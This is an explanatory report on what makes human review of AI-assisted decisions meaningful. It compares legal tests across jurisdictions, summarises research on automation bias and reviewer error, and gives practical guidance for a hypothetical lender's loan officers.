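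Rahmat Lim notes that listed systems in finance already running before 15 August 2026 have until 1 September 2027 to comply, while those that start running in the six months after 15 August 2026 have only until 1 March 2027. The law also makes the deployer liable for damage that a high-risk system causes even when everyone has followed the rules, with a few exceptions such as force majeure. The deployer can then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer. This liability gives lenders a financial reason to want reviewers who catch errors, whatever counts as compliance.

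Vietnam's central bank has drafted further rules for banking. According to VietnamPlus' *Central bank moves to tighten AI use in banking*, the rules would let customers complain about decisions based on AI and require banks to assign staff to review those complaints. The central bank had expected the rules to take effect in March, but they were still a draft in April. In *Vietnam draft circular on AI deployment in banking* (2026), Baker McKenzie expected the central bank to issue them later in 2026.

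Elsewhere in ASEAN, binding rules on AI oversight are mostly still in preparation. Malaysia's digital minister said on 5 October 2026 that an AI Governance Bill would reach Parliament early next year, and two Indonesian presidential regulations on AI were awaiting signature in September, as Kashyap reports. Singapore's financial regulator has published good practices for how banks manage AI. It can't fine a bank for departing from them, but it can take departures into account when it inspects the bank. In the Philippines, efforts to regulate AI remain scattered across agencies with overlapping mandates, write Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026), in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*

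Some of these countries have binding data protection laws that address some automated decisions. Indonesia's 2022 law lets people object to decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or significant effects. The Philippines' 2012 law gives people access to information about automated processes that are likely to be the sole basis for a decision that significantly affects them. Neither law specifies what a human must do before a decision stops being solely automated, so it is unclear whether the officer's click would be enough, as it was under the GDPR before regulators answered that question.

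### The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues

Researchers have tried to define effective oversight without reference to any one statute. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets four conditions and counts a person as effective in this role "if and only if" they meet all of them.

Causal power is the ability to influence the system in ways that matter for the overseer's goals. An officer whose screen has only an "approve" button has no causal power. Adding a "reject" button gives the officer some power over each case, but none over the model.

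Epistemic access means having enough relevant knowledge. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops about designing oversight work, describes this as knowledge of the system, its current state, the possible interventions and their consequences. The officer clearly lacks this knowledge, so a second button is of little use because the officer can't tell when to press it.

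Self-control is the capacity to act autonomously and stay attentive. It is separate from causal power and epistemic access, although someone who has a seizure at the controls loses self-control and may lose the other two as well. An officer could have the whole file and full power to change the result but be too exhausted by the end of a shift to take anything in.

Most of the legal tests omit the last condition, fitting intentions. An overseer who is unwilling to make the effort the role requires is ineffective even if the other three conditions are met. The officer may only want to clear the queue, perhaps because the lender pays a bonus for speed. According to the workshop study, designers can't stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

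The conditions are useful for diagnosis because each failure has a different remedy. For example, training the officer in automation bias would not supply a missing button or missing documents. The conditions are harder to use as a pass mark because Sterz and colleagues give no general threshold. They accept that the necessary level of knowledge and power varies with the context, so the same oversight may be effective in one setting and ineffective in another.

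The "if and only if" in this definition raises a difficulty. An attentive, well-meaning officer could read every document, be able to change every decision, and still approve most of the 400 loans that applicants will struggle to repay, because nothing in the files predicts it. If the officer met all four conditions, the conditions were not sufficient for effective oversight. If the officer lacked enough epistemic access, the definition still holds, but the lender could discover that lack only from the missed payments months later.

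Gaube and colleagues instead define effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. People can take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detect its errors and decide whether to override them, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The lender needs at least error detection, which the officer can't provide if she sees only a score.

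### Where the tests agree and where they differ

The tests most often require that the person have the power to change the outcome. Most also require the person to understand the system's output. The table compares the tests and applies each to the officer, on the generous assumption that the screen has a second button and the lender allows the officer to use it.

| Test | Power to change the outcome | Understanding of the output | Other information about the case | Does the officer pass? |
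|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | Required | Not mentioned | Probably not |
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Required | Required, as competence | Required | No |
| UK, "meaningful human involvement" | Not specified | Not specified | Extent of profiling counts | Very probably not |
| California | Required | Required | Required | No |
| Vietnam's AI law | Required for high-risk systems | Not specified | Not specified, though approval must be "independent" to keep a lender off the list | Unclear |
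| Sterz and colleagues | Required | Required | As the context demands | No |

The tests differ most clearly on whether reviewers must consider information beyond the system's output. Suppose a lender trains its officers to understand the score perfectly but shows them nothing else. The lender could reasonably argue that it meets the EU AI Act's test, because the five abilities the Act lists all concern the system, but it would have no such argument under California's definition. California's rule is better for individual decisions, because understanding how a model works rarely reveals that it is wrong about a particular applicant.

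The tests also differ on whether the person has to use these abilities. The EU and Vietnamese AI laws mostly require that people be able to oversee and intervene. California requires them to review and analyse, and the GDPR guidelines expect them to consider the data. Sterz and colleagues fall in between, requiring willingness to make the effort but no particular action in each case. If an officer can open the whole file on screen but never does, the lender might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act but would fail California's test.

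The consequences of failing these tests also differ between laws. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a high-risk system without proper oversight breaches the law. Under the GDPR, the lender needs an exception for its automated decisions, while under UK law it can usually keep making them if it provides the safeguards. In Vietnam, a sham approval might put the lender's system on the high-risk list and subject it to the duties that follow.

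None of the legal tests sets a minimum catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. A lender could satisfy the wording of all these laws by giving its officers the documents, training and authority and having them open every file, and most of the 1,000 errors could still get through.

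## Why human reviewers miss machine errors

Psychologists' studies of pilots and control-room operators suggest that loan officers would miss machine errors even at a lender that met every legal test. But reviewers in some workplaces have corrected a good share of a machine's mistakes, and a lender can learn from how those workplaces differed.

### Automation bias

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. A loan officer makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong output. For example, the model misreads an applicant's income and recommends refusal, and she refuses the loan even though the payslip shows the right figure. She makes an error of omission when she overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the lender's software also marks suspicious documents, she may accept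 a forged payslip because it carries no mark.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick observed both errors in a simulated flight task in 1999. Some participants worked with ordinary instruments, while others also had a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Participants who had it did worse at monitoring than those who didn't. They missed events it failed to announce, and they followed recommendations that contradicted both their training and fully accurate instruments. In a passage quoted in *Black Box Warning*, the researchers argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to think through everything they have.

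Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated system that the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists put 79.7% of mammograms in the right category when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

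These figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without AI. A simulated study of 223 health professionals included that baseline, and wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The review also reports that junior and non-specialist clinicians agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

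Clinicians did better in a study of heart tracings that *Black Box Warning* also cites. They did not correct a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Even so, patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10% of cases.

### Complacency and fading attention

Complacency means checking less because the system has a good record. An officer might open every bank statement in her first week and one in ten by her third month. This could seem to her a sensible use of time, since 19 out of 20 checks confirm the model's recommendation. Dratsch and colleagues relied on a similar effect when they gave their radiologists ten correct suggestions first.

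Reviewers can also become less attentive without having come to trust the model more. Late in a shift, a tired officer with no particular faith in the model may open the bank statement and look at a large debt repayment without taking it in. A manager could find signs of complacency in the lender's logs, but this officer's entries would look normal because the officer did open the statement.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects both problems to a change in the person's role. People who only watch a task, rather than doing it themselves, gradually lose track of what is going on. People also tend to handle routine decisions with quick rules of thumb and find it hard to switch to careful analysis halfway through. The paper bases these claims on earlier research and presents no experiment of its own. One of its examples is software developers who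 have become so distant from the code an AI system writes for them that they struggle to find even simple faults. Fatigue from repeated approval requests is a related problem for people who supervise AI agents.

### Rare errors

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with volunteers who searched cluttered images for a target, much as a baggage screener looks for a knife. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did, probably because people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner.

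The experiment used pictures rather than loan files and involved no AI, so its percentages don't carry over to the lender, but the direction of the effect probably does. The lender's officers see an error in one application out of 20. If a better model cut that to one in 100, there would be 200 errors a month instead of 1,000, but the officers would probably miss a larger share of them.

Applicants could still be better off. Suppose the officers miss 20% of errors with the old model and 30% with the new one. The number of missed errors would fall from 200 a month to 60. But the officers would correct only 140 errors a month, down from 800, for the same 20,000 reviews. A model can therefore be worth improving even if officers miss a larger share of the errors that remain, but it then makes sense to ask whether reading every file is still the best use of their time.

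### Anchoring on the first answer

A reviewer who sees an answer before forming her own tends to stay close to it. Suppose a loan officer would put an applicant's risk of default at 10% if she read the file without a score. Instead, she sees the model's estimate of 30% first, then reads the same file carefully and settles on 20%. If the lender refuses anyone above 15%, the applicant is turned down because the officer saw the model's estimate first.

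This officer read everything, so she was not complacent. She may not even trust the model much, since a colleague's estimate could have had the same effect. The lender would therefore help her more by redesigning the review to change what she sees first than by telling her to take more time.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with an AI system's decision more often when they saw it before making their own. In most experiments on wrong advice, though, it is hard to separate anchoring from automation bias. A radiologist who copies a wrong category from an AI system may have trusted the system (automation bias), or may have looked at the image with that category already in mind (anchoring).

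### Loss of skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The more an automated system does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about the current situation, yet they must take over when the system fails. At the lender, an officer who once assessed applications from scratch may slowly forget how to read a self-employed applicant's accounts, and one who joined after the model was introduced may never have learned.

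The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the periods before and after several centres began routinely using AI to help find adenomas. HMP Global Learning Network reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Exposure to AI still predicted lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

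Romańczyk told *Fortune* that the result surprised him and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025). Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that other factors might have influenced the findings (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). The study was observational, so changes in workload or in which patients were examined with AI could also have lowered detection.

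It also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not whether they noticed the AI's mistakes, so the link to oversight is indirect. The link is still plausible, because a doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas unaided is less likely to notice one the software missed.

### Doctors with faulty chatbot advice

A language model gives a reviewer more to check than a single score does, because its advice comes with reasons that may sound convincing even when the advice is wrong. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a model helped doctors, using 50 doctors and up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to the model and 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Access therefore helped little, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points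 higher than the doctors who worked without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the opposite risk, that doctors would accept wrong advice. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

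The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The preprint concludes that wrong advice induces automation bias even in AI-trained doctors.

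The trial had no group that worked without AI, which weakens this conclusion. A doctor who recognised and ignored every wrong recommendation would still have lacked the correct advice that the other group received, and so might have scored lower. Some of the 14-point difference could reflect this. The trial does show that doctors with 20 hours of training were still far from immune to bad advice, and that the quality of the advice affected their results even though they did not have to use it.

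In a follow-up with 72 AI-trained doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT, researchers again put serious errors into three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small. The result still suggests that the other doctors could have done better with the same knowledge if they had been shown which cases to doubt.

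### Overrides that don't correct errors

Reviewers can also fail by disregarding a system's advice when following it would serve them better, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) found this in a large experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Their participants included the kind of staff a lender would employ.

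The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a short test. Job applicants added up numbers for five minutes, and loan applicants decided how much of an invested loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had added more sums or returned more money.

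About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI model that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest from a "fair" model that did not. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning had little effect, since the professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians, as the model did.

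The reviewers reproduced the model's bias even though they often departed from its recommendations. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation. They overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic one more often when its recommendations matched those preferences. A lender that counted overrides would have found many and might have concluded that its staff were correcting the model.

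Two features of the design limit what a lender can infer from the study. The professionals saw only the facts that the generic model had used, so they had no document or conversation that could show it was wrong about an applicant. Their pay also depended on picking good performers, and the generic model was the more accurate of the two in the researchers' tests, at 92% against 85% for loans. Some participants may have knowingly put money before fairness. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, they said they saw their role as representing their employer and asked for more guidance on when to override.

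It can also be hard to say what the right decision would have been. The experiment measured whether choices favoured one group, but whether a choice is discriminatory under EU law depends largely on context. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this makes it hard to establish whether an AI system has unduly influenced an overseer.

### Call screeners who corrected wrong scores

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the risk that a child would have to leave home scored 18 or higher, workers could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

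The county later discovered that the tool had been reading some records as zero and had therefore shown workers scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

The workers' decisions followed the tool's risk estimates more closely than before, so they had not ignored it, but they followed it less when it was wrong. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. Even when the tool understated the risk of removal by more than 12 points, workers investigated high-risk families about as often as when it showed the risk correctly.

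The later investigations support the workers' judgement. Among investigated families with scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those that should not have been marked. Except at the top of the scale, they didn't clearly treat overstated scores differently from correct ones. Most wrong scores were close to the correct ones. The study counted a score as correct if the same model would have produced it from correct data, so it doesn't show that workers could spot families for whom the model itself was mistaken.

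De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest several reasons for the good results. The workers heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They also had time to look and the freedom to disagree. The study was retrospective, so the researchers could not test which of these reasons mattered most.

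The workers may never have thought of themselves as catching errors. If they judged each family mainly on the call and the records, their decisions would stay closer to the true risk than to the faulty score. They apparently didn't discover the fault. The researchers think the workers might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs, but the workers might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

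### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Their October 2026 follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, uses AI agents to find and process new studies, and covers only generative AI. Both express results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

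| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

On average, AI improved people's work, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The second finding is less certain than the first. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss found in 2024 disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. In the 2026 analysis, only 171 results allow a comparison with the better of the two. The AI agents that extracted the data may also have made mistakes, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

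A loss of this kind could happen at the lender even if the officers were catching errors. Suppose they correct 400 of the model's 1,000 wrong recommendations but also change 1,000 of its 19,000 correct ones to wrong decisions. The lender would make 1,600 wrong decisions a month, and its accuracy would fall from 95% to 92%. The false override rate would be only about 5%, but because correct recommendations far outnumber wrong ones, the officers would add more errors than they removed.

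Results varied widely around these averages. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same set-up for different tasks. In identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

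This complicates human oversight, because organisations often adopt AI where it outperforms their staff. A lender may still need human reviewers for legal or ethical reasons, but it should not assume that having an officer review a model's decisions will make them more accurate.

### What helps reviewers, and what experiments leave open

Having information that the model lacks or has misread seems to matter most for catching its errors. The hotline workers had such information, while the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not. For the same reason, an officer can correct a misread income by checking the payslip, but not a wrong prediction that nothing in the file contradicts.

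A reliable sign of when to doubt the system also helps. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The more informative the adviser's confidence was, the more often participants outperformed both the adviser and their own unaided judgement. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, perhaps because that confidence was often uninformative.

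Explanations had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Practice doesn't reliably help either. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when they were told how the algorithm worked. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks increase overreliance, and that having to answer to others reduces automation bias.

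Dividing the work between a person and an AI may be more promising than having the person recheck the whole decision. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

The lender can't use these experiments to predict what its own officers would catch. Researchers need enough errors to measure, so they use many more than a good system makes. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and in half of the cases with flawed ChatGPT advice, compared with 5% of the lender's applications. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most trials with doctors also use written cases, and a session of an hour or so can't reproduce months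 of habit. Rarer errors and long habit could both lead reviewers to miss a larger share of errors in daily work than the experiments suggest.

Reviewers could also perform better in real work than in experiments. A loan officer may know the local employers, can phone the applicant, and may have to answer for a bad decision. Participants in an experiment usually have none of this, and they may take less care over an invented patient than a real one.

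Studies of real workplaces avoid these problems but often lack a correct answer to compare decisions with. The lender eventually learns which borrowers fail to repay, but it never finds out which of the people it refused would have repaid. Its ordinary records therefore can't show how many of the 600 wrongful refusals its officers let through.

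## Setting up the review of individual decisions

A lender that wants its officers to catch the model's errors has to choose the reviewers, give them authority to disagree, budget their time, decide what they see and in what order, and have them record their reasons. These steps work best in the order listed. A lender that starts from its existing headcount limits how long each review can take before it has worked out what a review involves.

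### Choosing the reviewers

Reviewers should be people who could decide the case without the system. Someone who has never assessed a self-employed applicant's accounts can agree with the model's recommendation but can't tell when it is wrong. The call workers in Allegheny County who corrected many faulty risk scores had learned to decide cases before the tool arrived.

A job title is weak evidence of this ability, so the lender could test candidates for it. It might give each candidate 50 old applications without scores and compare their decisions with those of its most experienced officers. The test takes five hours at six minutes a file. The lender can also check the candidates' decisions against repayment records, but only for loans it granted.

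Overseers also need to maintain this ability over time. Mitchell and colleagues want deployers to rotate their overseers, train them to recognise signs of fatigue and set up processes that preserve skill in the underlying task. For example, each officer could spend one afternoon a month deciding applications without seeing the model's score. Someone has to review these applications anyway, so this takes little extra time. The lender should still compare the officer's decisions with the model's recommendations before informing the applicants, because an officer working alone may be less accurate than the model.

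One person rarely has all the knowledge oversight requires. Gaube and colleagues describe arrangements in which an operator monitors single outputs, a domain expert reviews borderline cases and developers analyse the system's behaviour over time. They stress that an organisation has to assign and train people for each role. At the lender, most officers could review ordinary files while two specialists handled self-employed applicants. Every officer would need to know what information the model uses and what it leaves out, but none would need to know how to retrain it.

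### Giving them authority to disagree

Most legal tests of meaningful oversight require that reviewers have the power to change the outcome. A loan officer may formally have that power and still have reason not to use it. Suppose she overrides a refusal and the borrower stops paying. Her name is on the loan, and her manager can see that she overrode the model. If she confirms a wrongful refusal instead, the applicant goes elsewhere and nobody at the lender learns of the mistake. An officer who wants to avoid trouble will therefore confirm refusals, even if her employer has told her to use her own judgement.

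The lender can correct some of this imbalance by assessing officers on a sample of all their decisions, including those where they agreed with the model, and by asking whether each decision was reasonable given the information in the file. A default on its own shouldn't count against an officer, since some loans the model recommends also go bad.

If agreeing with the system takes one click and overriding it takes a form with ten fields, a busy officer will override only when she is very sure. The lender should make the two choices equally quick, or at least ask for a reason in both cases. It should also drop any bonus for speed and let officers override without a supervisor's approval, unless they need the same approval to agree.

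Officers also need guidance on when to disagree with the model, as professionals said after the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The lender's written guidance could let officers override the model when a document contradicts its data or the file contains a relevant fact it doesn't use, but not on a general impression of the applicant. The guidance should also name someone to contact when an officer suspects a fault that affects many cases. ASEAN suggests such escalation, with a higher body reviewing the riskier systems and uses.

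### Budgeting their time

If a proper review takes six minutes, the lender's 20,000 applications a month take 2,000 hours. A full-time officer might have 130 hours a month for reviewing after breaks, meetings, training and leave. The lender therefore needs 16 reviewers. With four, it has 520 hours, or about 1.6 minutes per application. That may be enough to read the recommendation and glance at a payslip, but hardly enough to compare three months of bank statements with the income on the form.

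The six-minute figure should come from measurement. The lender can time experienced officers as they carefully decide a sample of applications without the score, then add the time needed to compare their decision with the model's and write a reason. The average can mislead because files differ. If nine in ten applications take four minutes and the tenth takes 24, the average is still six, but an officer with a target of ten files an hour will be under pressure to rush the difficult one. A monthly allowance of review time therefore works better than a limit per file.

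Demand also varies. If applications rise to 24,000 in a busy month, the same 16 reviewers have only 5.2 minutes for each. The lender should decide beforehand how it will handle such a month, for example by telling applicants to expect a longer wait or by bringing in trained staff from other teams. Without a plan, reviewers will probably read faster without anyone recording that the review has become weaker.

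### The dispute over Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one officer could clear the lender's 20,000 applications in less than seven hours.

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for the diagnosis. According to former employees, claims that didn't match went to the company's medical directors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said 50 claims took about ten seconds.

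These reviewers were qualified doctors, so a lack of competence was not the obvious problem. According to the former employees, the doctors lacked time and information, and the company counted their output. ProPublica described monthly scorecards showing how fast directors had cleared PxDx cases. One director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. At six minutes each, those claims would have kept 47 of the lender's reviewers busy for the same period.

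Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, defended it on grounds of cost. Manual review would have required many more medical directors, and Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay small claims than to examine them. Under that practice, the insurer bore the cost of mistakes. After the change, patients could face bills for claims that no one had properly examined. They could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% of them to do so, according to an internal document.

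Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a fact sheet, Cigna adds that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims. It also denies that the process uses algorithms or artificial intelligence. If so, PxDx falls outside the ASEAN Guide, but it still shows that a signature can be weak evidence of review. None of Cigna's figures show how long a doctor spends on a claim before denying it.

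Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors operated the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that this wording cannot be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

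At that stage of a case, a court must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked. The court also found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law.

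The lawsuit continues with two named plaintiffs, after a third left in August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Later that month, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of policyholders. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

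The House Committee on Energy and Commerce also asked Cigna for documents. ProPublica reported that the committee's chair cited figures from a different part of the business, Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, where patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so 80% can't be taken as the error rate for all refusals. It still suggests that a second review can correct many mistakes made in the first.

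### Deciding what they see

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be incorrect, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority found this use of the data discriminatory.

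The tax authority wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The unexplained scores were only one cause. The authority also applied the rules so harshly that a small paperwork mistake could cost a family the whole year's benefit, and better information on the screen would not have changed those rules.

It could still have helped with the review itself. If an official knows that a gap in the childcare records raised the score, she can ask the parents about the gap. Without a reason, she knows only that the family's score is high, and may look for something to confirm the suspicion. An official who saw nationality among the reasons might also have questioned the model, which even a careful review of a single file would not have led her to do.

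At the lender, the officer should see the application, the payslips and bank statements, and the figures the model took from them. If the model recorded a monthly income of $2,300 and the payslip next to it shows $3,200, she can spot the error in seconds. The screen should also list what the model doesn't take into account, such as a new job that starts next month. Outside information of this kind helped reviewers most in the studies of human error.

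### Deciding when they see it

Reviewers tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, so the lender might hide the AI's recommendation until the officer has recorded her own. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and they took no longer over the task. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

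Recording a judgement first could hurt a lender whose model is usually right. If it made officers two percentage points less likely to accept any recommendation, they would correct 20 more errors a month but wrongly reject 380 more correct recommendations. The lender therefore needs a rule for disagreements. The officer could check the file again for the fact that explains the difference, and a second officer could decide if she can't find one. If a second officer spent six minutes on each of 2,000 disagreements a month, this would take 200 hours, or more than one and a half extra reviewers.

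A lender can also delay the recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

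At the lender, a 30-second delay would waste no time if the officer spent it reading the file, but she might just as easily spend it looking at her phone. She has only 1.6 minutes per application, so the delay would also take up about a third of that time. Pauses make sense where officers have enough time but don't use it, and they won't make up for a lack of staff.

Explanations are less reliable than they seem. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The useful part of an explanation seems to be what the reader can check. For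 example, the officer can check "rent of $900, from the March bank statement" against the statement, but she can't do the same with "Affordability: weak".

Displaying the model's uncertainty can also help, as the traffic-light ratings seem to have done for AI-trained doctors, provided that the display separates right answers from wrong ones. The lender can check this in its own records by counting how often the model was right in cases where its stated certainty was 90%. Officers may stop reading files marked with a green light, so it might be better to mark only the doubtful cases.

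This evidence gives the lender good reason to show the officer inputs she can check in every case, and to ask for her own judgement before she sees the recommendation whenever she has time to form one. It is much less certain that either measure keeps working, because none of these experiments followed people through months of routine work. An officer who is used to the procedure could enter "approve" as her first judgement every time and change it once the recommendation appears.

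### Recording their reasons

A written reason should name the fact that decided the case. A note such as "Payslip shows $3,200, model used $2,300" lets a colleague check the decision, while "agree with model" shows only that the officer clicked. Even at 20 seconds each, notes on all 20,000 applications would take 111 hours a month, most of one reviewer's working time. The lender could save some of this time by asking for full reasons only for refusals and for cases where the officer's first judgement differed from the model's. For the rest, the officer could tick a box for the main document she relied on.

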